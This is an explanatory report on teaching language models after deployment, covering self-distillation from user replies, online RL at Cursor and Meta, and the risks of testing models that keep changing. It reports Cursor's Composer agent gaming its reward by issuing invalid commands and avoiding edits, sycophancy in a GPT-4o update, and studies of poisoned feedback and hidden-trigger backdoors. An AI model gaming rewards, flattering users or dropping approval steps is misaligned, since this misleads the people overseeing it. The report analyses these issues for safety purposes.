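Sutton, who co-wrote the study, was referring to the ideas behind this algorithm when he said on the Sequoia Capital podcast that catastrophic forgetting is curable. The published results support a narrower claim, that the algorithm can cure loss of plasticity in fairly small networks. In the experiment with 100 kinds of pictures, the researchers kept training on the old pictures specifically to keep forgetting from affecting the results. Resetting idle units does little harm to the busy ones, but the algorithm does not stop ordinary training steps from overwriting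 the busy ones.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same problem in language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, 5 billion tokens at a time, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle they measured how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese, then discarded the copy. At first, practice in other languages helped. Eventually every model began to learn Vietnamese more slowly, and larger models reached that point later:

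$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \, P^{0.83}$$

P is the number of weights and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins. A model with ten times as many weights can train on 6.7 times as many tokens before it declines. The formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion weights, and after about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. The small Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it may have passed this point.

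The formula marks the start of a slow decline, not the point where a model stops learning, and the effect was small enough that differences between languages often hid it. Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when the researchers mixed all eight languages, so sudden changes of task aren't the only cause. The experiment did not test continual backpropagation, so it doesn't show whether the method would help language models of this size.

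### How far laboratory sequences resemble deployment

Most of these experiments change tasks abruptly, whereas a firm's work usually changes gradually. *SPRInG* (2026) divided real people's writing histories, which included product reviews, into five periods each. Topics, vocabulary and style all shifted more between the first and last periods than chance variation in a person's writing would explain. The histories contained no markers of when a preference had changed, or of whether a difference reflected a preference at all.

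Real work also repeats. The bookkeeper bills old clients every month, so new data would contain much of the old work and provide some replay without any planning. Forgetting could therefore be less of a problem in deployment than in a laboratory sequence where old tasks never return. But the model could still lose its ability to translate a letter if nobody at the firm had asked for a translation since the spring.

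Deployment also requires many more updates. Luo's sequence has five tasks and Paula's has three, while a firm that trained its assistant every working night would make about 250 updates a year. If each update preserved 99.9% of an unrelated ability and the losses compounded, 78% would remain after a year. At 99.99%, 98% would remain. A test with three or five tasks is too short to distinguish these two rates. The language-plasticity experiment ran for hundreds of updates, but it measured how well the models learned a new language, not how much they forgot.

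## Methods that turn experience into weight changes

A firm that wanted to train its assistant every working night would first need training data. The bookkeeper's message "no, the PO number goes at the top" contains neither a finished invoice for a model to copy nor a score for RL to use. Researchers have found several ways to turn such messages into weight updates, mostly on small models.

### Learning from the user's next message

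A model can usually correct an invoice after reading a bookkeeper's complaint about it. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses this ability for self-distillation, in which a model learns to do without a hint what it can already do with one. The hint is the user's reply to the model's original response.

1. Software takes three things from a conversation: the request x, the model's answer y and the user's next message o.
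2. It gives the model the request again, this time with the next message and an instruction to let it guide the answer. The model doesn't write a new answer. It goes through its old one and gives each token a new probability.
3. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the message towards its probabilities with the message.

The learning signal for token i of the old answer is

$$A_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

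where π is the probability the model gives and y with the subscript <i is the part of the answer before that token. Suppose the assistant began the invoice with the date, a choice to which it gave a probability of 70%. With the complaint in view, it gives that choice 5%. The signal is then −2.6, and training makes the choice much less likely. The complaint hardly affects the tokens in the client's address, so their signal is near zero and training leaves them alone.

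The full objective compares all possible next tokens at each position, including ones the model didn't write:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}) \,\|\, \bar{\pi}_\theta(\cdot \mid x, o, y_{<i})\right)$$

KL is the divergence that *RL's Razor* linked to forgetting. The bar means that the version with the message stays fixed during each update.

The training data came from 14,000 real conversations, which yielded about 50,000 exchanges. An earlier team had selected the conversations for signs that the user was dissatisfied or wanted a change. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers, so the models in the experiment learned from reactions to other models' answers. The table shows scores before and after training.

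| Model | Chat quality | Following instructions | Hard prompts | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, random conversations | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

Most of the gains are small, but they come from the users' reactions. When the researchers instead trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the answers in the same conversations, its chat score fell from 37.9 to 18.9.

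The method can also adapt a model to one person. Another model simulated a user who preferred short, casual summaries for beginners. After 50 exchanges, a judge model rated the adapted Qwen3-4B above the original 85% of the time, and after 200 exchanges, more than 95%. When the user's taste reversed after 250 exchanges, the model adjusted. But the original model did about as well with a short description of the user's preferences in its prompt.

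### How widely a correction should apply

The bookkeeper's correction concerns only one client, but self-distillation makes it part of the model's default behaviour. Nothing in the objective stops the model from applying it to other clients' invoices. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with SLIFT, a system that splits each message into separate points and determines what to learn from each.

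The test is whether a fully valid answer to the original request could have left out what the user later asked for. No valid invoice has the wrong total, so a corrected total should change the model's default behaviour. A valid invoice can have the purchase-order number further down, so the system treats a correction to its position as a refinement that applies only in some cases. The system learns nothing from unrelated requests, such as the bookkeeper also asking for a poem.

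SLIFT trains two adapters. The first learns the general corrections by self-distillation, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. The second takes the request and the first adapter's answer, then either leaves the answer alone or writes an instruction for revising it. Its input includes no old feedback, so it could apply this client's format correctly only if the request identified the client.

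The researchers tested Qwen3-8B and Ministral3-14B on new requests after training on feedback from simulated users. These are average scores:

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Ministral3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 49.2 | 49.8 |
| Best search of old conversations | 49.0 | 49.6 |
| Best memory system | 47.5 | 48.1 |
| Self-distillation on the whole message | 49.6 | 48.7 |
| SLIFT, general corrections only | 51.9 | 51.4 |
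| SLIFT, both adapters | 55.9 | 53.2 |

Search and memory systems did worse than no adaptation. They would probably do better on a test where the same client returned, because an old conversation would then contain the answer. Self-distillation on whole messages barely helped one model and hurt the other, which supports sorting the feedback first.

The second adapter also needs training examples in which the right decision is to leave the answer alone. Without them, Ministral's instruction-following score dropped from 69.7% to 57.6%, below the unadapted model's 65.9%.

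Li and colleagues also compared simulated feedback with real feedback. An AI annotator judged the feedback relevant, specific and actionable in 97.0% of the simulated tasks, compared with 50.4% of real users' tasks. Comparing the same kinds of task hardly narrowed the gap. After training on real feedback, Ministral's win rate on new requests from real users rose by only about one percentage point. Real people would therefore probably need more than 50 exchanges to teach a model their taste in summaries.

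### Lessons from many attempts

An agent exploring an unfamiliar program may get no comments from a user, only error messages and other results of its actions. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns from such records. The model reads its attempts one after another and adds lessons to a growing list. Training then uses the same sort of self-distillation, with the list in place of the user's message. The improved model produces better records as it runs, and the cycle repeats.

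At each point in the records, the model generates only its next action, and training compares that action with what the model would have done with the lessons in its context. Because this requires only the records, a developer could train the model without access to the customer's systems.

The Microsoft team tested this on two small grid games, with the rules removed from the instructions. In Sokoban the player pushes a box to a target, and in Frozen Lake the player crosses a grid with holes in it.

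| Share of games won | Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| No experience | 7.5% | 7.3% |
| Own lessons in the context window | 18.2% | 23.8% |
| Own lessons trained into the weights | 21.4% | 31.1% |

Lessons worked much better than raw records, which brought the Sokoban model to only 10.9% in the context window and 7.8% after training. The small Frozen Lake model also did much better after training on its own lessons than on those from the larger Qwen3-4B, which brought it to 22.7%. If this holds more widely, a firm that trains a new model on lessons from last year's model might not get their full benefit.

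Training the model on its own outputs barely changed its general ability to follow instructions, while training it on outputs from the version that could see the lessons reduced that ability. The largest model, Qwen3-8B, was tested only on Frozen Lake.

The Frozen Lake grid is three squares by three. If the start and goal are in opposite corners, as in the game's original rules, there are 21 ways to place the two holes. The 128 test maps must then contain many repeats, and the model had probably seen most of the layouts in training. Sokoban's six-by-six grid is a better test, but the trained model still lost almost four games in five.

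### Reusing recent work

Common RL methods such as GRPO have a model attempt the same task several times and compare the results. A deployed assistant gets only one attempt at a task, such as sending a client an invoice. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) keeps recent attempts in a buffer and trains on them repeatedly to try to learn more from each one. It uses this replay mainly to learn faster, whereas the forgetting experiments used replay to protect old abilities.

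One processor answers requests while another trains an adapter and loads each new version into the running model. The customer's software uses the model as an ordinary chat service throughout.

The test had 100 scenarios in which Qwen3-8B had to follow complicated rules while another model tried to persuade it to break them. The attacking model adapted as Qwen3-8B improved. Forgetting is the average drop, in percentage points, from the best score on earlier scenarios.

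| Method | Success on scenarios not yet seen | Forgetting | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | | | 27.2% |
| Examples in the context window | 28.3% | 8.9 | 24.1% |
| REINFORCE++ (RL) | 37.0% | 8.3 | 43.9% |
| PPO (RL) | 37.6% | 5.4 | 49.0% |
| Self-distillation | 61.2% | 4.2 | 75.2% |

The final figures cover scenarios the model had already trained on, so the scores on unseen scenarios better indicate how it would handle the next attack. Self-distillation clearly performs best on both.

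With REINFORCE++, keeping attempts in the buffer longer for reuse improved results up to 25 updates, but training collapsed at 50 because the old attempts no longer resembled what the model would do. Self-distillation still worked at 50. CLaaS also needs a program to check whether each attempt followed the rules. A firm could write one that checks the position of a purchase-order number, but would struggle to write one that checks the tone of a payment reminder.

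### Training data that the model writes for itself

Training a model once on a short text teaches it very little. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, therefore have the model rewrite new information before training on it. Given a passage, their system, SEAL, produces a "self-edit", such as a list of facts that follow from the passage. The update is

$$\theta' = \mathrm{SFT}(\theta, SE)$$

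where θ is the model's weights, SE is the self-edit and SFT is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, here with an adapter.

RL trains the model to write useful self-edits. The model writes five self-edits for each of 50 passages. The system trains a separate copy of the model on each self-edit, tests every copy with questions about the passage without showing it the text, and rewards the self-edit whose copy scores highest. The table gives the share of questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly after two rounds of this training.

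| Training text | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and self-edits before RL | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's versions | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and self-edits after RL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

A 7-billion-weight model learned to write slightly better training material for itself than GPT-4.1 did, but it still got more than half the questions wrong. The researchers chose passages that the model could fully understand when they were in its context window, so a saved note would be more reliable for a fact like a client's address.

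SEAL needs questions with known answers, and ordinary office emails don't come with them. Testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, so testing the 250 in a round takes two to three hours if the tests run one after another. When the researchers applied self-edits in sequence, the model's scores on earlier passages gradually fell.

SEAL was also tested on visual puzzles with a 1-billion-weight Llama model. RL raised the share of self-edits that led to a correct answer from 20% to 72.5%, but the test used only eight puzzles, chosen because the model could solve them with the right training settings. A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), uses Qwen3-8B, which is only slightly larger than the Qwen2.5-7B model in SEAL's text experiments.

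### Changing only a few memory slots

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) try to limit forgetting by giving the model a layer with a million memory slots. Each slot holds a list of trainable weights rather than readable notes, and the model looks up only a few slots for each token.

Updating every slot that a new fact touches would still cause forgetting, because some of those slots help with grammar or common knowledge. The method therefore scores each slot by

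$$s_i = \frac{c_i}{C}\,\log\frac{B+1}{b_i+1}$$

where c_i is how often the new material uses slot i, C is its total number of look-ups, B is the number of batches in a sample of general text and b_i is how many of those batches use the slot. Suppose the new material makes 10,000 look-ups and the sample has 1,000 batches. A slot with 40 look-ups that also appears in 900 batches scores 0.0004. One with 20 look-ups that appears in only three batches scores 0.011, about 26 times as much. In the main experiment, training changed only the 500 slots with the highest scores at each step.

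The researchers taught a 1.3-billion-weight model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, then tested it on a separate set of factual questions. Its score on those questions fell by 11%, compared with 71% when they trained an adapter and 89% when they trained all the weights. The model with the 11% drop learned at least as many of the new facts as the other two.

An existing model doesn't have such a layer, so in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) replaced three layers of a 0.5-billion-weight Qwen model with memory layers. This damaged the model, so they had to retrain the new layers on general conversations before teaching it anything. The model then learned new facts and forgot less than it did with full training. They also tried another rule for choosing slots, which helped on one dataset and slightly hurt results on another.

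Lin and colleagues acknowledge that searching stored documents is the natural way to handle facts today. They hope memory slots could one day hold skills, such as what a coding agent learns from its mistakes, but they didn't test this. A skill may be harder to confine than a fact, because the model would need it in many contexts.

### Weights that change while the model reads

Test-time training does away with the separate training run. A model normally predicts each next token only in order to write, but it can also do this for text it is reading, where the right answer is the token that follows. As *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) points out, every prompt therefore contains its own training examples. The basic rule, as given in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), is

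$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla \ell_t(W_{t-1})$$

where W is the changeable weights, ℓ_t is the error in predicting token t, ∇ gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. As the model reads a client's letters, the rule makes the client's names and habitual phrases more probable. This can work even in a network with no attention, which would otherwise know nothing about the text except the latest token.

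Updating every layer after each token would be slow and would stop the hardware from processing many tokens at once. In-place test-time training (TTT) is more practical because it updates only a few layers after each chunk of text, and researchers have run it on Qwen3-8B. It resets the weights before the next input, so it is more like a compressed context window than lasting learning.

The survey *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) groups this approach with Titans, a design whose memory component also changes during use. Nested Learning, which Google researchers proposed in 2025, extends the idea by updating some parts of a network after a short stretch of text and others only after a very long one. In principle, the fast parts could learn the bookkeeper's correction immediately, while the slow parts would change only if the same pattern kept recurring. The researchers demonstrated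 it with language models of up to 1.3 billion weights, which they trained from scratch.

### Eight methods under one protocol

All these results come from different tests, so they can't show which approach is best for a particular kind of change. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* ran eight methods on Qwen3-8B, with the same sequences of tasks:

- **Prompt editing.** GEPA tries rewritten instructions and keeps the ones that score best, and ACE maintains a playbook.
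- **Supervised training.** Plain fine-tuning copies correct answers. SDFT does too, but also pulls the model towards its own previous version.
- **Reinforcement and preference training.** GRPO rewards successful attempts, and the method labelled SDPO learns from pairs of better and worse answers.
- **Context compression.** This group includes In-place TTT and Cartridges.

A cartridge is a set of trained numbers that stands in for a long text. The model writes thousands of questions and answers about the text, and the system trains the cartridge on them. The cartridge is the size of the intermediate results the model would save for 2,048 tokens, and the software loads it in front of each request. The model's own weights stay fixed.

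| What changed | Did best | Did badly |
|---|---|---|
| New domains: tool use, then finance, then biology | SDFT | GEPA and ACE forgot; compression learned little |
| Facts on Wikipedia | GRPO, then SDPO | Plain fine-tuning and SDFT learned almost nothing |
| Company reports over six years | SDFT and Cartridges | GRPO, GEPA and ACE |
| Results of the agent's own actions | No winner, as only two methods took part | Every method on ten-step tasks |

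**New domains.** SDFT was the only method that ended with all three scores at or above their starting levels. GEPA gained almost 40 percentage points in finance, then lost nearly all of that gain while learning biology. The loss may be due more to the protocol than to a weakness of prompts, because the test made GEPA rewrite one prompt for every domain, whereas a firm could keep separate instructions for each kind of work. Answers in the wrong format also scored zero, so some of the apparent forgetting may have been formatting errors.

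**Changed facts.** This test used 500 facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, and also checked whether models retained facts that hadn't changed. In the first version, GEPA learned the most new facts, but it had an advantage because its optimiser chose prompts by their score on changed facts. SDFT seemed to do serious damage, as its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. The damage disappeared when the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct answers and removed edits that altered only formatting. In this second version, GRPO and SDPO scored about 0.22 on the last set of new facts, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model.

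Even the best methods therefore learned little. Each training method went through the 500 facts only once, in about 16 updates, and SEAL's experiments suggest that a single pass over the original wording is rarely enough. More training, or several rewordings of each fact, could change the ranking.

In a test of slow, noisy change, the models read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020 and predicted whether the share price would rise over the next 30 days. SDFT's accuracy on future years reached about 62%. If that figure comes from the 50 test reports of the last year, SDFT got 31 right, and coin tosses would do at least as well about 6% of the time. GRPO probably did badly because many of its rewards were due to luck.

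**Accumulating interactions.** Each step in these tasks depended on what the agent had done before. In one task, the agent had to create an email label, rename it and then apply the renamed label to a message. An ACE playbook raised Qwen3-32B's success rate on three-step tasks from 32.4% to 46.5%, but the researchers didn't test whether the playbook worked on new tasks. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from zero to 40.0% on three-step tasks but only to 6.7% on ten-step ones. Qwen3-8B was trained on successful runs by larger models, so the result shows that a small model can benefit from a stronger model's experience, but not whether it can learn from its own.

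Unlike the method of the same name from Kleine Buening and colleagues, the study's SDPO doesn't use a user's next message as a hint. The comparison therefore doesn't include the most promising approach for a correction like the bookkeeper's.

### Larger models, longer use and hostile users

Ministral3-14B is the largest model whose weights changed in these experiments. Grok 4, at 3 trillion weights, is more than 200 times as large. Self-distillation might work better at that scale, because it depends on how well a model interprets a user's complaint. Qwen3-8B improved on every test after training on the selected conversations, while Qwen3-4B got worse on hard prompts. But two sizes of one model family are weak evidence. A stronger model would also make fewer of the simple mistakes that users point out, so it might have less to learn from.

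None of the experiments followed a model through months of real use. The longest test of personalisation had 1,500 exchanges. In that test, a Qwen3-8B model learned three preferences in turn and kept the earlier ones, but the preferences were compatible and the user was another model. CLaaS used 100 scenarios. In a year, an office assistant would receive many more requests, some of which would contradict earlier ones or come from colleagues who disagree.

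Learning from some feedback would also be harmful. An employee might object every time the assistant asks for approval before making a payment. With that objection in its context, the model would stop asking, and self-distillation would teach it to stop asking by default. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't by itself tell a harmless signal from a hostile one. SLIFT discards points that conflict with the original request, but the model being taught judges which ones conflict. And if a request to pay a bill doesn't mention approval, the objection might not count as a conflict.

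CLaaS faced a hostile user, but a trustworthy program scored its answers. An attacker who could influence the scores, or whose messages the model learned from directly, would be a much harder test. Researchers could run such a test by adding a known share of misleading corrections to a stream of honest ones and measuring how many of the misleading ones change the model's behaviour towards other users.

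## Systems that already learn from their users, and what wider use would require

Most of those experiments used small research models and simulated users, but a few companies already train the models in their products on what real customers do.

### Cursor's two models

Cursor is a code editor with AI built in. Its Tab model guesses a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a company post from September 2025, describe how the model learns from these choices. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is

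$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

which is positive only when p is above 25%. Training therefore teaches the model to show nothing when its chances are lower than that.

Because this is on-policy RL, Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can take the next training step. With more than 400 million requests a day, a step takes one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so they accepted about as many as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) but saw fewer they didn't want. For example, if the old model made 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 300, the new one would make 790 and they would accept 303. Unwanted suggestions would fall from 700 to 487.

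Cursor later applied the method to Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that each cycle collects billions of tokens of live use, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor releases the new version if it doesn't do significantly worse on a set of tests. The cycle takes about five hours. In a live comparison, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and waiting time fell by 10.3%. The post gives no margins of error and no comparison with the same effort spent on simulated tasks. It is good evidence that live training can work on a coding agent, but not that it works better than the alternatives.

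Composer also learned to game the reward. Cursor had been discarding attempts in which the agent gave a tool an invalid command, so the agent learned to avoid a bad score by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the agent was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than on a benchmark, because people who need working code soon complain. This argument is persuasive for code, because code often fails visibly.

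Everyone who uses Composer gets the same weights, so one programmer's correction is a tiny part of each update. Cursor says it is exploring versions for particular organisations, which would be closer to an assistant that learns one firm's work.

Recommendation systems learn from use too. *From Understanding to Action* (2026) describes one that chooses advertisements for local services on Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. A language model produces guidance once a day, and a much faster model, trained continuously on new interactions, chooses the advertisements. In a seven-day test on about 13 million users, revenue was 4.5% higher than with the existing system. The test compared two complete systems, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from continuous training. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), also from Kuaishou, makes a narrower comparison, in which training on users' reactions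 raised watch time by 0.61% and training on scores from a separate reward model raised it by 0.54%.

### What chat assistants learn between releases

General assistants change more slowly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in about its first year, each involving new training after pretraining.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of learning through successive releases. Meta made 15 versions of a model that plays invented characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each round, the team filtered users' conversations for privacy and safety, removed near-duplicates and chose a varied sample. Annotators compared answers, then the team trained a new model and tested it on users for seven days. Seven of the eight models released after the public launch raised engagement, the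 best by 19.4% on one measure. Over the project, the share of answers that violated a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%.

The annotators' preferences supplied most of the reward. Nie and colleagues found users' behaviour too noisy to serve as the main source of reward, even after extensive filtering. They used only two user signals to select training examples: whether the user continued the conversation and whether they gave a thumbs-up. They write that how to use such signals well in RL is still an open question.

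Suppose the bookkeeper's correction about one client's invoices entered a process like Meta's. The privacy filter might remove it, or the sampling might drop it as a near-duplicate of other complaints about invoices. Otherwise it would reach a new model weeks or months later, as one example among many. It should also have almost no effect on that model, because other users have different clients, so successive releases can learn what most people want from an invoice without learning this client's preferences.

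According to Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* (2026), Elon Musk announced in February that xAI's Grok 4.2 would improve every week from use and feedback. But Grok 4.2 is a shared model, and more frequent releases wouldn't by themselves teach it one firm's habits.

Companies that sell training to other businesses come closer to teaching a model one job. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts more than 20 startups built around some form of learning after deployment, which can mean better notes or instructions as well as new weights. In November 2026, one of them, Trajectory, announced $45 million in funding and opened its platform for training models on production data, according to TrustList's *Trajectory raises $45M Series A for a self-serve post-training platform*. Its software collects corrections, repeated requests and edits from a customer's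 product, and AI Engineer's *Trajectory* explains that the customer decides which of these to train on. In Pulse 2.0's *Trajectory Raises $15 Million To Build A Platform For Continual Learning*, its chief executive, Ronak Malde, names five AI companies as partners and says some of the systems are already in production. That makes it the most relevant launch since September, but funding and a customer list don't show how much the models improve.

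### When users reward the wrong thing

To learn from users, a system needs a signal that goes up when the work gets better. User approval is not always such a signal. For example, on 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping this behaviour in check.

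OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called it risky to use thumbs-up data at all. That may go too far, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

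Meta measured the trade-off in its Meta AI chatbot, where users can put a heart on an answer but do so for only about 0.1% of answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict hearts and added its score to the chatbot's rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, a small weight on hearts raised their number by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. Helpfulness scores fell further as the weight rose, and safety scores fell in both versions. With too much weight on hearts, the chatbot learned to sign off with "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often leave a heart at the end of a friendly chat. The predictor also sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because users seldom give them hearts.

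Cursor's argument that users expose a model's tricks therefore holds when people can see the failure, but not when they enjoy it. A delayed result is usually a better signal than a rating. For example, whether an edit is still in the code later is better evidence of its value than whether the programmer liked it at first. For an invoice, the equivalent would be whether the client paid without a query. Even clicks can mislead. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open imitation of Cursor's method that counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, even if they were interrupted by a phone call.

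### Poisoned feedback

Some users will mislead a model on purpose. Transformer points out that fixed weights protect against this, because hostile users could easily make a model racist if it updated after every chat.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one ordinary user could change what a 7-billion-weight model tells everyone, using only prompts and votes on the model's answers. Hundreds of such interactions could implant invented facts, false financial news or insecure programming habits, with little effect on general benchmark scores. In one set of experiments, the hostile examples made up a tenth of the training data, a far larger share than one person would contribute in a popular product. But the paper cites evidence that the number of bad examples matters more than their share, so a large user base may offer less protection than it seems to.

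Honest feedback can make the problem worse. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers from a copy of the model that had been told to answer in German. The lists contained no German, but every request for a list included the name Michael. The trained model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists, made without the German instruction or the name in the request, the model answered in German to 72% of test prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't.

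In a more harmful version, the poisoned examples showed a model cheating on small tasks after an instruction to care only about passing the grading program. Adding clean examples raised the share of broadly harmful answers under that instruction from 6.7% to 15.7%, but didn't change it under a normal instruction. The researchers suggest that when the trigger appears in every example, the model can't separate its effect from that of the task, but it can learn from clean examples of the same task that the trigger makes the difference.

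A product with many users would supply such clean examples automatically. A company could check each customer's data separately, find nothing harmful, and still train a hidden fault into the combined model. In one series with 30,000 examples in total, the effect was strongest when 30% were poisoned and absent when all of them were, so a safety test that uses only poisoned data could miss it. Researchers had prepared these fixed datasets, and unrelated clean data didn't produce the effect on its own, so it is unclear how often this would happen in a live product.

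### Which action earned the reward

A code suggestion is one action, and the programmer reacts within seconds. An agent that closes a firm's monthly accounts might take 200 actions before the bookkeeper says the total is wrong. The simplest kind of RL would make all 200 less likely, even if only one was a mistake. Over many attempts, the correct actions would become likely again because they also appear in successful runs, but a single firm closes its accounts only twelve times a year.

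Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a finished result. According to the blog Random Chaos, Cursor used self-distillation for a later version, Composer 2.5, with a written hint at the point where the agent had gone wrong. This focuses training on the right step, but a person or another model still has to find that step. Malde's talk on long runs with many tool calls, in AI Engineer's *Scaling up Continual Learning* (2026), lists unstable training and leaking hints among the remaining difficulties.

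### Old abilities and other people's data

A five-hour cycle allows about 1,750 updates a year, and each one can damage the model's existing abilities. Cursor's tests guard only the abilities they cover. Replaying old examples during training also helps, but a company that trains on customer data may have to delete a customer's examples when that customer leaves.

The lessons also have to stay with the people they concern. If a shared model trains on the bookkeeper's files, someone at another firm might be able to extract a client's details from it. Hillel and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers recovered training data from trained models. Meta filters out some private material before training, but a filter can miss details that identify a client only in context. The hosting company Baseten, which runs Trajectory's models, keeps each customer's models and access keys separate.

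Separate weights for each firm would prevent leaks between firms, but a correction from the payroll clerk might still surface in the chat of a colleague at the same firm. Each model would also have less data to learn from. Cursor needs large batches because its reward is noisy, and one firm's invoices would make a very small batch.

### Testing a model that keeps changing

A safety test covers one set of weights, so if those weights later change, the result applies to a model that customers no longer use. At Davos in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi said that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid for a model that learns after release, according to Transformer.

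Suppose each update has one chance in a thousand of introducing a serious fault that the tests miss. The chance of at least one such fault in a year is then about 0.5% with five updates and 83% with 1,750. The true difference would be smaller, because a small update is probably less risky than a large one, but frequent updates still need much more reliable tests. They also leave less time for testing. Automated tests fit into the five hours between updates, but OpenAI's reviews include experts who spend significant time with each new model, and in April 2025 those experts were the ones who sensed a problem. A developer could compromise by limiting how far the weights may move from the last fully tested version and repeating the slow tests at regular intervals.

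Live comparisons can catch some faults that tests miss. Baseten splits requests between each new version and the old one, and switches over only if the new one does better. This works for products with many users. If an update cut the share of invoices an assistant gets wrong from 5% to 4%, the firm would need about 6,700 invoices from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard. At 1,000 invoices a month, that would take more than a year. Cursor Tab gets the same number of requests in about three seconds. A firm with its own version of a model would have to rely instead on a saved set of past jobs with known answers.

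The company needs to be able to undo a bad update. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions late on the Sunday after the release and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. If a model is updated every five hours, a fault found after three weeks could be 100 updates old. Restoring the version from before the fault would also discard everything useful the model had learned since, unless the company had kept a record of what went into each update and could retrain without the bad data.

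### What a million adapters would cost

Giving each user an adapter would solve part of the separation problem and make it easy to undo a lesson. The usual kind, LoRA, adds the product of two thin tables to a large table of weights W:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns and the adapter has a rank of 16, then B is 8,192 by 16 and A is 16 by 8,192. Together they have 262,144 weights, compared with 67 million in W. With adapters on four such tables in each of 80 layers, the total is about 84 million weights, or 168 megabytes at two bytes each. Adapters for a million users would take about 168 terabytes. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing them would cost around $3,400 a month. A full copy of a 70-billion-weight model for each user would take more than 800 times as much space.

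Training costs far more than storage. Suppose the system trains each user's adapter on 100,000 tokens every night. At six operations per weight per token, a million users would need 4.2 × 10²² operations a night, which adds up to the compute used to train Chinchilla every two weeks. Keeping the original weights fixed saves up to about a third of that, while self-distillation adds passes through the text. Sharing hardware also helps. According to gmagazine, Trajectory and its partners trained many adapters on one shared system and ran experiments 2.81 times as fast as with a separate set-up for each customer.

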